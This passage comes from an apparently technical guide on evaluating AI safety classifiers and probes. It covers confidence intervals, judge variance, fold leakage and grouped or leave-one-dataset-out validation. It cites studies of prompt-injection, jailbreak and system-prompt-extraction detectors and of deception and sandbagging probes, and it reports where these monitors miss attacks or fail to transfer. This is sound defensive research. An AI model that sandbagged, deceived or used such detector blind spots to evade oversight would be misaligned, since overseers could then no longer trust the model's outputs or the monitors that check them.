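The interval $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$ relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. To test how many scores are enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

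The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and it can be larger for rates near 0 or 1, which safety evaluations often measure. With 100 prompts and a true attack success rate of 5%, the ordinary interval covers the true rate only about 88% of the time under the binomial distribution.

In the extreme case, an attack never succeeds in 100 attempts, so the estimated standard error is zero and the ordinary interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from $\theta$ rather than $\hat p$. The other is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After $S$ successes in $n$ attempts, the rate has a Beta$(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$ distribution, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For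 no successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit is 3.7% for the Wilson interval and 3.6% for the Bayesian one. For the probe that caught 9 of 10 misaligned examples, the ordinary interval would run from 71% to 109%, the Wilson interval from 60% to 98%, and the Bayesian one from 59% to 98%.

In the simulations, both methods had close to 95% coverage even for small samples. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the nominal level, but the interval is usually wider than necessary. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from a narrow range, the Bayesian intervals, which use a uniform prior, were also too wide at small sample sizes, though the excess width shrank quickly with more data.

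They disagree with Miller mostly about small samples, since they accept the ordinary interval for thousands of questions. They decline to name a cut-off because it depends on the case. There is little reason to use the ordinary interval for a single rate, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. To compare two models on the same small set of questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

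### Wording, temperature and the choice of judge

All these intervals treat the measuring procedure as fixed. Another evaluator might word the judge's instructions differently or use a different judge, and would get a different score from the same responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. Its safety experiment used 141 responses from four language models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Three other language models judged each response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions at three temperatures and repeating each combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

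Disagreement between judges about which responses were safe accounted for 43.9% of the variance, more than any other source. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Messing had a language model paraphrase the instructions, so instructions written by different people would probably vary more. The percentages depend heavily on the statistical model. The judges called 94% of responses safe, and on a logistic scale the share of variance from judge disagreement rises from 44% to 87%.

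In this experiment, ordinary 95% intervals covered the target 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources of variance. When language models rated political ideology on a numerical scale, the figures were 49% and 93%. The target in both cases is an average over possible wordings. An evaluator who only wants the rate from one named judge with one fixed prompt doesn't face this extra uncertainty, but few readers of a safety report care about that rate for its own sake.

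Adding prompts reduces only part of the error. Disagreement that varies from response to response averages out as responses are added, and Messing estimates that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by 38.7%. But if a judge is consistently stricter, or a wording shifts every score in the same direction, the resulting error stays the same however many prompts there are. In large evaluations, ordinary intervals therefore become narrow around a value that another reasonable set-up would not reproduce.

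Using three judges and three wordings, with one judgement for each combination, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judgement per response. The full design cost 120 times as much and would reduce the error by only another 3%. Most of the benefit thus comes from varying the judges and wordings, and very little from asking the same judge the same question again. Averaging over judges does not remove any bias they share, and only a comparison with careful human labels could reveal it.

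Folds can't expose these errors either. Suppose a developer tries ten combinations of judge and wording and reports the one that makes the model look safest. Choosing the combination on half the prompts and scoring it on the other half removes the advantage that came from luck with particular prompts. But a lenient judge will be just as lenient on the held-out half, so the score will look stable and still be too favourable.

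## How do related prompts leak between folds, and how should folds be drawn?

A k-fold score is a fair estimate only if the prompts in the test fold are independent of those in the training folds. If a test prompt is a reworded training prompt, the classifier has already learned something about it, and the score no longer averages out to the true accuracy $A(g)$. This overlap is called leakage, and repeating the validation does not remove the bias it causes.

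### Where related prompts come from

Related prompts are common in safety data because they are easy to produce. A developer can fill one template with many requests, paraphrase or translate a seed prompt, or disguise it by replacing letters with digits. A document too long for a classifier becomes several chunks on the same subject. Public datasets also overlap, so a developer who merges several may get some prompts twice.

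Data for response judges often contain several models' answers to the same question. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) trained small response judges on 563,216 prompt-response pairs built from 9,968 prompts. Each question appears with up to 16 attacked language models, and can appear several times per model because attack techniques and temperatures vary. Prompts from the main sources have about 99 responses each. With five random folds, a test response to one of these prompts would have about 79 other responses to the same question in the training folds. A question that drew a harmful answer from one model may well have drawn harmful answers from others, so a classifier could score well by memorizing questions instead of using the responses.

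### Seven siblings in training

Take the earlier example of 1,000 prompts made from 100 templates with 10 variants each, and shuffle them into five folds of 200. Every test prompt has nine siblings, meaning other variants of its template. Each sibling is in the training folds with probability 800/999, so the average number of siblings in training is

$$9 \times \frac{800}{999} \approx 7.2.$$

About 98% of test prompts have at least five siblings in training. The chance that a given prompt has none is about one in 2.3 million.

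Suppose all variants of a template have the same label, and a classifier has learned only which label goes with which template. It gets every variant of a familiar template right and guesses on unfamiliar ones. It scores 100% in random five-fold validation, but would be right only half the time on new templates.

Real classifiers usually learn something more general as well. Suppose one is right on 95% of prompts from familiar templates and 80% of prompts from new ones. Its random five-fold score will be about 95%, and the pooled interval from the earlier section will run from 93.6% to 96.4%. Every partition leaks to almost the same extent, so ten repetitions might give averages that agree to within a fraction of a point. This would make the score look steadier, even though accuracy on new templates is 15 points lower.

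The 95% is still a reasonable estimate for new variants of the existing templates, and developers may want this figure too, since attackers reuse published jailbreaks.

Increasing the number of folds makes the leakage worse. With $k$ random folds and groups of $m$ related prompts, a test prompt has about $(m-1)(k-1)/k$ siblings in training. In the example, this is 4.5 with two folds, 8.1 with ten, and all 9 with leave-one-out validation. Using only two folds would not help much, since only about one test prompt in 500 would have no sibling in training.

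### When leakage lowers the score

Leakage makes the score too low if related prompts have opposite labels. Developers often build such pairs so that a classifier cannot classify prompts correctly by topic alone.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports this problem with probes that detect conflicts between a text and what a language model remembers from its training. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a collection of questions with passages that contain the answer. Each example has two versions, one with the usual answer in the passage and one with a different answer in its place. Yen trained a logistic regression on 852 activations from these examples. With a random split, its held-out accuracy at layer 8 of the language model was 24.4%. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, the accuracy was 56%.

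In a random split, many test items have a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label. The probe gives similar activations similar scores, so it tends to give the test item the near-copy's label, which is wrong for that item. If a probe always did this, and guessed whenever the near-copy was not in the training data, its accuracy on an 80/20 split would be about 10%.

The same thing can happen without matched pairs if the labels are balanced within a topic. Suppose a template has five harmful and five harmless variants. If a harmful one is in the test fold, four of the other nine are harmful and five are harmless, so the training data probably contain more harmless ones. A classifier that always predicts a template's majority label in the training data would score about 26% with five random folds and 0% with leave-one-out validation. Stratifying by class does not prevent this,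 because the imbalance arises within each template.

The same effect probably explains why some probes trained on true and false statements about cities scored below 50%. A researcher had trained the probes on a version of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, expecting them to find little of use. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, and the training part happens to get more of the true ones, the test part must get more of the false ones. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth will then do worse than chance on the test.

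An accuracy far below 50% on balanced data therefore suggests a faulty split. An ordinary-looking accuracy does not rule one out, because a dataset may contain both templates with a single label and pairs with opposite labels, and the biases they cause can partly cancel.

### Keeping groups whole

Grouped k-fold validation prevents known relatives from falling on both sides of a split. The steps are:

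1. Give every row a group label from the records of how the data were made, such as its template, seed prompt, question or parent document.
2. Search for near-duplicate text and link the rows that match.
3. Merge all groups that share a link. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C look quite different.
4. Assign whole groups to $k$ folds, keeping the number of prompts and the share of harmful ones as equal as possible across folds. This balancing makes the procedure stratified. A simple way to do it is to start with the groups that are hardest to balance and put each into the fold where it evens out the class counts most.
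5. Train and test as in ordinary k-fold validation. Keep groups whole in any inner division too, for example when choosing a layer or a threshold.
6. For another repetition, shuffle the groups and assign them again.

In the example, each classifier now trains on 80 templates and is tested on the other 20. The classifier that only memorises templates scores about 50%, and the more realistic one about 80%. As in ordinary k-fold validation, the score tends to be slightly too low, and using more folds reduces this bias. Here, the extra folds don't add leakage.

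The inner division in step 5 also needs grouping, even though it does not produce the reported score, because a random inner split favours the settings that best recognise siblings. Yen concluded that held-out accuracy under a leaky split could not be used to choose a layer.

Jeon and colleagues used the stratified form with five folds and one group per question. All responses to a question went into the same fold, whichever model, attack or temperature had produced them. This tests the judge on new questions, but with attack techniques and target models that also appear in the training folds. They grouped only rows with identical question text, and their 14 source datasets overlap, so a slightly reworded copy of a question from another dataset could have ended up in a different fold.

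The same principle applies to a single hold-out. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override the instructions given to a language model. They divided 35,000 prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping each seed prompt in the same set as all its paraphrases and disguised versions. They published the split with checksums so that anyone can verify that it has not changed. A fixed split lets different teams compare detectors on the same prompts, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the prompt families were divided differently.

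Grouping related prompts matters even when the language model is frozen, if developers use some of the prompts to adjust the scoring. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors tell students what they want to hear. Its prompts come in "trap families" of six variants with a common core. In each subject area, the developers refined their scoring rubric on 18 families and reported results on the other 42. If they had split individual variants at random instead of by family, they would have tuned the rubric on prompts closely related to the test prompts.

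### Finding relatives by their text

Datasets, especially public ones, often lack records of how they were made. Developers then have to find related prompts by comparing the texts. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a way to do this for 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa are evaluating their own commercial detector, so their method is more useful here than their scores.

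Goehausen and Sousa break each prompt into "shingles", the overlapping strings of five consecutive characters. They measure the similarity of two prompts with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct shingles the prompts share divided by the number that occur in either. Checking every pair directly would take about 73 million comparisons. MinHash avoids this by condensing each prompt into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar prompts have many of the same numbers. Goehausen and Sousa link prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, and combine these links with any records of which chunks came from the same parent prompt. In their data every prompt fitted into one chunk, so the groups came from the text comparison alone.

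A threshold of 0.8 is strict enough that changing three words in a prompt of about 35 avoids detection. A prompt of that size, about 200 characters, has 196 shingles, and replacing one six-letter word with another changes up to 10 of them. If 10 change, the two versions share 186 out of 206 shingles, a similarity of 0.90. A second replacement lowers the similarity to 0.81, and a third lowers it to 0.73. If a template of this length has a 50-character slot for the harmful request, two variants with entirely different requests have a similarity of about 0.57. The text comparison would miss most of the groups in a dataset like this, so a record of the templates is much more useful.

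Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also link unrelated prompts that contain the same standard phrases. It would not help with translations or encoded text, which may share almost no shingles with the original. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their method can miss these, as well as aggressive paraphrases, and plan to add sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers. Embeddings should catch more paraphrases, but somebody still has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as related.

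Probes need a further check because they take activations as input, and different rows can have the same activations. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that identical or highly similar activation pairs had leaked across the folds of a control experiment, and corrected this by grouping them.

### How large is the gap?

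Developers can run the validation with both random and grouped folds and compare the scores. Goehausen and Sousa do this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{random}} - F_1^{\text{grouped}}.$$

They define the gap but do not print a value for it.

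An earlier version of the paper used grouped folds without balancing the classes, which mixed the effect of leakage with the effect of folds having different shares of harmful prompts. F1 depends on that share as well as on the classifier. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, F1 is 0.92 if half the prompts are harmful and 0.86 if a fifth are. Balancing the folds removes most of this effect. The gap between scores from grouped and ungrouped folds also varies somewhat with the split, so it makes sense to average it over several partitions of each kind.

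A gap near zero is reassuring only if related prompts were grouped together. As Goehausen and Sousa point out, if every row is in its own group, the grouped folds are just random folds, and comparing the two cannot reveal leakage.

They also shuffle the true labels, compare the classifier's existing predictions with them, and take the chance-level result as evidence against leakage. But predictions will always match shuffled labels at chance level, however much the classifier has memorised. A better control is to give each template a random label that all its variants share, and then retrain. Nothing in the text of a new template can reveal its label, so any accuracy clearly above chance under random folds must come from recognising templates. Shuffling labels row by row before retraining would not work, because variants of the same template would no longer share a label.

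None of the three designs comes with a measured difference between random and grouped folds. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) gives the clearest figures, though from another field: models that sort purchase records into categories. Putting identical items on the same side of the split lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, from 43.8% to 40.4% on one dataset and from 87.1% to 83.0% on another. For simpler models that work from the words in the text, the random split overstated accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 points.

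In the random split of the first dataset, DistilBERT had an accuracy of 54.0% on test items that also occur in training and 29.6% on those that do not. This 24-point gap is far larger than the 3.4 points that grouping removed, probably in part because recurring items are easier to classify anyway. The gap therefore probably overstates the leakage, but 3.4 points may understate it, because grouping left near-duplicates and shared brand names in place.

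Zolfaghari found a much smaller gap for safety probes. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but wrong answers, and trained probes to tell their activations apart. Grouping the data by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019, and by less than 0.007 for most models. But each question had one honest and one dishonest example, so a probe could not have learned the label by memorizing the question. A small gap is expected with this design, so the result is weak evidence about datasets where related prompts all have the same label.

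The same probes' AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on the surface wording of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with their AUROC of at least 0.91 on MMLU, whose exam questions are worded quite differently, so something else about the paraphrase test may have contributed to the drop.

Leakage can also change which model looks better. *Refnd* (2026) shows this with biological sequences, which fall into families much as prompts do. In a random split, 1,494 of 1,725 test sequences closely resembled something in the training data, and a neural network beat a linear model by 0.065 in the correlation between predicted and true values. With less overlap between training and test data, its lead shrank to 0.022, and under a split that strictly enforced a similarity limit, the linear model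 was slightly ahead. A large fine-tuned classifier might similarly beat a simple probe under random folds because it is better at memorising templates.

### What grouped folds cannot fix

Prompts can be related through their style even if they share no text or seed. In PIDS-Bench, one language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the paraphrases for two attack types that had few real examples. The best detector Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.9974 on test prompts generated this way and 0.9825 on test prompts from real sources. They note that separating the seed families does not remove the generator's style, and they treat the detection rates for these two attack types as upper bounds. The generated prompts may also be easier to classify, so the difference between the two F1 scores does not by itself measure leakage.

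Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that style matters. They added 419 harmless prompts about security topics to the training data, after removing any that also occurred in the test sets. The same detector's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 harmless test prompts written in a similar way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on 872 harmless prompts from public collections. Testing only on the first set would have made the problem look solved. Holding out a whole source might have revealed this, but grouping by seed or by near-duplicate text could not have.

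Some datasets combine every item of one kind with every item of another. Suppose developers wrap each of 50 harmful requests in each of 20 jailbreaks, which makes 1,000 prompts. Every prompt shares its request with 19 others and its jailbreak with 49 others. If the developers merge all prompts that share either, they get a single group of 1,000 and cannot form folds. They could group by request, which tests new requests in familiar jailbreaks, or by jailbreak, which tests familiar requests in new jailbreaks. To test new requests in new jailbreaks, they can hold out 10 requests and 4 jailbreaks, test on the 40 prompts that combine them, and train on the 640 prompts that contain neither. The other 320 prompts go unused in that fit, and testing every prompt once takes 25 fits.

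Very unequal groups cause a different problem. If one attack family accounts for 300 of 1,000 prompts, one of the five folds must have at least 300 prompts. When that fold is the test set, the classifier trains on at most 700 prompts, none of them from the most common attack family. Developers must also decide whether to average over prompts, which gives the large family 30% of the weight, or over families, which weights each equally. These averages estimate different quantities, and the choice should depend on the prompts the classifier will receive in use. The data of Jeon and colleagues also have unequal groups, with about 99 responses per prompt from the main sources and fewer than 6 from the others, but their folds stay nearly balanced because even the largest groups are a tiny fraction of the data.

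Finally, there may be too few groups. Five-fold validation needs at least five groups, and if the harmful prompts come from only four of them, at least one fold will have no harmful prompts and therefore no detection rate or AUROC. Using fewer folds solves this but leaves fewer groups for training. Repetition also helps less when there are few groups. Six groups can form three folds of two in only 15 ways, and if each group is its own fold, there is only one partition, so repeating the validation can change only the random seeds.

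## What changes when whole datasets or attack families are held out?

Grouped folds test a classifier on new templates, but those templates still come from the same datasets and attack families as the training prompts. Developers can hold out a larger unit instead, and their choice determines what the score estimates:

| Unit held out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | Performance on new variants of known templates |
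| Whole templates | Performance on new templates from known sources |
| Whole attack families | Performance on a new kind of attack |
| Whole datasets | Performance on prompts from a new source |

Repeated k-fold validation on pooled data gives the first estimate, or the second if the folds are grouped. Repetition makes either estimate more precise, but neither one measures performance on new attack families or new sources.

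In leave-one-dataset-out validation, developers with $J$ datasets train $J$ classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and test each classifier on the dataset left out of its training. They must also choose layers and thresholds without using that dataset. Leave-one-family-out validation works the same way with attack families. The two can give different results because a dataset may contain several families and a family may occur in several datasets.

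### Seventeen datasets, held out one at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied leave-one-dataset-out to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The 18 public datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract passwords. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, which left 17 to hold out. The main classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, and Fomin compared its AUROC under random five-fold validation and leave-one-dataset-out:

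| Language model | Five-fold | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the classifier misordered one pair in 250 under five-fold validation and one in 11 on unseen datasets. Six of the datasets come with official test sets. The AUROC on those test sets was 0.997, no lower than under five-fold validation, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin chose the layers for the Gemma and Qwen models by their leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so these models' figures in the right-hand column may be slightly too high.

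Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the 0.912 is only 0.911 to 0.915. But the AUROC pools scores from 17 classifiers, and some may give generally higher scores than others. A harmless email scored by one classifier can then outrank a malicious prompt scored by another, even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. This probably accounts for part of the gap, as the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. It doesn't account for all of it, because a single classifier scored every prompt in BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, and its AUROC there was only 0.655.

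The results also varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy on the safeguard dataset was 97.9% on its official test set and 96.7% when the whole dataset was held out of training. On the jayavibhav dataset, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the classifier caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent using Llama's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's.

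Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts. With both AdvBench and HarmBench removed from the training data, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each dataset had improved accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents or tool outputs, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than holding out single datasets.

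### Shortcuts and duplicates

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset's style or formatting. This is easy to do, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with 89.1% accuracy.

To see how far the detectors relied on such signals, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of them active for any one prompt. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after dataset $i$ is removed. The retention of the feature is

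$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if removing a single dataset cuts its weight by more than half ($r_j < 0.5$). Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and for Llama the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven attempts to reduce the gap, such as reweighting the training data, improved accuracy on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 points.

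Fomin argues that the single-class datasets do not cause the accuracy gap, because five datasets with both kinds of prompt still show an average gap of 12.5 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifiers tested on those five had also trained on the single-class datasets and could have learned shortcuts there.

An audit of the collection found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts shared between harmless-only datasets. Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out eliminates leakage from this overlap, but it seems to cause leakage, because when a prompt occurs in two datasets, holding out one leaves the copy in the training data. The duplicates therefore probably raised the accuracy on unseen harmless datasets, and Fomin agrees that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap. Developers should remove or link such copies before they hold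 out a dataset, as they would for grouped folds.

### Deception probes that rank backwards

The researcher who replicated Apollo Research's deception probes on five small models also ran a harsher test, training each probe on one dataset and testing it on two others. The three datasets were the role-playing dialogues, a set on insider trading with 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues, and a set on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) with 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues. This gave six combinations of training and test data per model, or 30 tests in total.

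Within a dataset, the mean AUROC on held-out dialogues was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, and 11 of the 30 values were below 0.5. Whether a probe scores just above or just below the researcher's original pass mark of 0.94 matters little compared with a drop this large.

The average includes probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, which usually gave the honest response the higher deception score. Their AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016. Reversing the scores would raise these AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to do this. The other 25 tests had an average AUROC of about 0.52, so transfer was poor even without this combination.

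One possible reason is the difference in format, since the role-playing data consist of free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests that something superficial separates the two classes. The researcher could not establish the cause. The agreement among all five models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the models were given the same texts. The experiment did not include the larger model that Apollo had studied, whose probes may transfer better.

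### Five hundred prompts with one request

Holding out an attack family can also be misleading if its prompts are too similar in some other respect. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families. The 500 test prompts from one family, SAA, all contain the same harmful request, so the detection rate on them might depend on that request as much as on the family.

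To find out, they built a wider set with 850 different requests and the same type of attack. They ran both sets through MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives:

| Language model | Detected, one request | Detected, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% |
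| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The detection rates barely changed, so the detector's failure on three of the models was not specific to one request. The 500 prompts could not have shown this because they all contained the same request. The binomial standard error of the 11.4% rate is 1.4 points, but that measures only how much the rate would vary across other samples of prompts containing that request. The AUROC fell more, from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna.

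The wider set still covers only one family and one choice of reference prompts. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were drawn. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their bootstrap intervals do not cover unseen jailbreak strategies.

### A detector with 99.98% recall on unseen families

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report a much better result. Their detector is designed to catch attempts to extract an application's hidden system prompt. It links similar queries from the same user into a graph, which a neural network then classifies. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn and measured recalls between 99.90% and 100%, with a mean of 99.98% and no false positives.

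The false-positive result covers only kinds of harmless prompt seen in training. Nayan and colleagues split the harmless prompts 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets without holding out any source. Each test set had about 1,000 harmless graphs. If these were independent, the Wilson interval for zero false positives would have an upper limit of 0.4%. In the main experiments, which mixed attacks into several streams of harmless queries, the false positive rate reached 3.4%. The comparison is rough because those experiments counted queries rather than graphs, but it suggests that the rate depends on where the harmless prompts come from.

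Other detectors show how large this dependence can be. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, the rate on prompts from real users was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test set that pairs unseen attacks with harmless prompts worded like attacks, which oversensitive detectors tend to flag. Developers who hold out an attack family should therefore hold out a source of harmless prompts too.

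The recall is harder to dismiss, but the four families all have the same goal and, in these experiments, produce many similar queries, which is the pattern the detector was built to find. When one family is left out, the other three still supply most of the same information. The detector's designers say it may be less sensitive to stylistically diverse queries. Their result is good evidence that the detector can recognise another attack of this type, but weak evidence about attacks that leave a different pattern.

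Recall was much lower with more varied families. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on harmful and harmless prompts that included none of their twelve jailbreak families. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, it detected an average of 40% to 71% of attacks across the families, depending on the language model. The average on Llama-2 was 71%, but the probe detected only 0.2% of the SAA prompts.

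### Detectors that somebody else trained

A frozen detector needs no folds, and any dataset its makers did not train it on can serve as the held-out one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors of prompt injection on BIPIA and on two benchmarks of AI agents that use tools. With thresholds set for 1% false positives on each benchmark, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, one of the agent benchmarks. PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so the 95.1% measures performance on a source it had trained on. The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated.

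Familiar text alone did not explain the results. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts in InjecAgent, but as short separate prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside longer tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of cases with texts it had seen and 55.8% of cases with new ones. Only nine texts were new, so the comparison is imprecise, but it is consistent with Liu's conclusion that a detector works best on inputs with the same form as its training data. The same problem occurs with harmless inputs. At its default threshold, another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

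Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the thresholds of three released detectors on one dataset and then applied them to other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. The sources had no near-duplicates in common, so the low miss rates did not come from copies shared among the test sets.

### Few sources give few scores

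Holding out $J$ sources gives only $J$ scores, however many prompts each source contains. If we treat the sources as a random sample, the standard error of the mean score is roughly $s/\sqrt{J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ scores.

Recall on the six all-malicious datasets in Fomin's main experiment is 42.8%, 55.8%, 71.4%, 79.4%, 90.8% and 98.9%. The mean is 73.2% and the standard deviation is 21 points, which gives a standard error of 8.6 points. With the t multiplier for six scores, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 51% to 95%. A binomial calculation on the pooled 23,120 prompts would give a standard error of only 0.3 points, because it treats these six datasets as the only sources of interest.

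With a standard deviation of about 20 points, as these scores have, the half-width of the interval is 32 points with four sources and 14 with ten. These figures are optimistic if the sources share methods or authors. The classifiers also share most of their training data, which the formula doesn't account for. The datasets aren't a random sample of all possible sources either, so the interval is at best a rough guide to how the classifier would do on a new source.

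Repetition does not help, because it adds no new sources. A logistic regression takes minutes per fit, so the main work is finding and labelling more datasets that really differ.

Developers should therefore publish every held-out score next to the mean. Goehausen and Sousa do this for their 16 benchmarks, and their chart shows one benchmark of role-playing prompts far below the average. Readers could not tell from a mean recall of 73% alone that Fomin's classifier missed more than half of HarmBench.

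## How much information does a set of related prompts carry?

Grouped folds keep a classifier from training on prompts related to its test prompts, but the test prompts are still related to each other. The same is true of prompts used to test a frozen model. Scores within a group tend to be correlated, so the average score is still unbiased but less precise than it would be with the same number of unrelated prompts.

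### The design effect

Suppose the $n$ prompts form $G$ groups of $m$. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$, two scores from the same group have correlation $\rho$ (the intraclass correlation), and scores from different groups are independent. The total score of one group then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big],$$

because $m$ scores have $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances. Adding the $G$ group totals and dividing by $n$ gives

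$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

If $\rho = 0.5$ for the 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, a classifier with 90% accuracy that gets one variant wrong has a 55% chance of getting any other given variant of the same template wrong, compared with 10% if the variants were unrelated. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. The standard error is $0.95 \times \sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.2$ points, and the 95% interval runs from 85.6% to 94.4%. The ordinary interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, and intervals calculated that way would cover the true accuracy only about 60%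 of the time.

Writing more variants hardly helps. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m},$$

which never exceeds $G/\rho$. With 100 templates and $\rho = 0.5$ the ceiling is 200, and 100 variants of each template, or 10,000 prompts in all, would be worth 198. If $\rho$ were also 0.5 in the data of Jeon and colleagues, their 563,216 prompt-response pairs from 9,968 prompts would be worth fewer than 20,000 independent pairs.

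All this applies to accuracy on new templates. If the target is accuracy on new variants of the same 100 templates, the differences between templates add no error because the templates are fixed. Only the variation within templates contributes, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.5/1000}$, or 0.67 points, compared with 2.2 points for new templates.

### Why re-splitting does not help

A frozen model has the same average score under every partition, so repeating the validation leaves the standard error at 2.2 points. The same is true of a trained classifier that makes the same errors in every fit, even after ten rounds of grouped five-fold validation. The remaining uncertainty is about templates not yet written, and repartitioning only reuses the existing ones.

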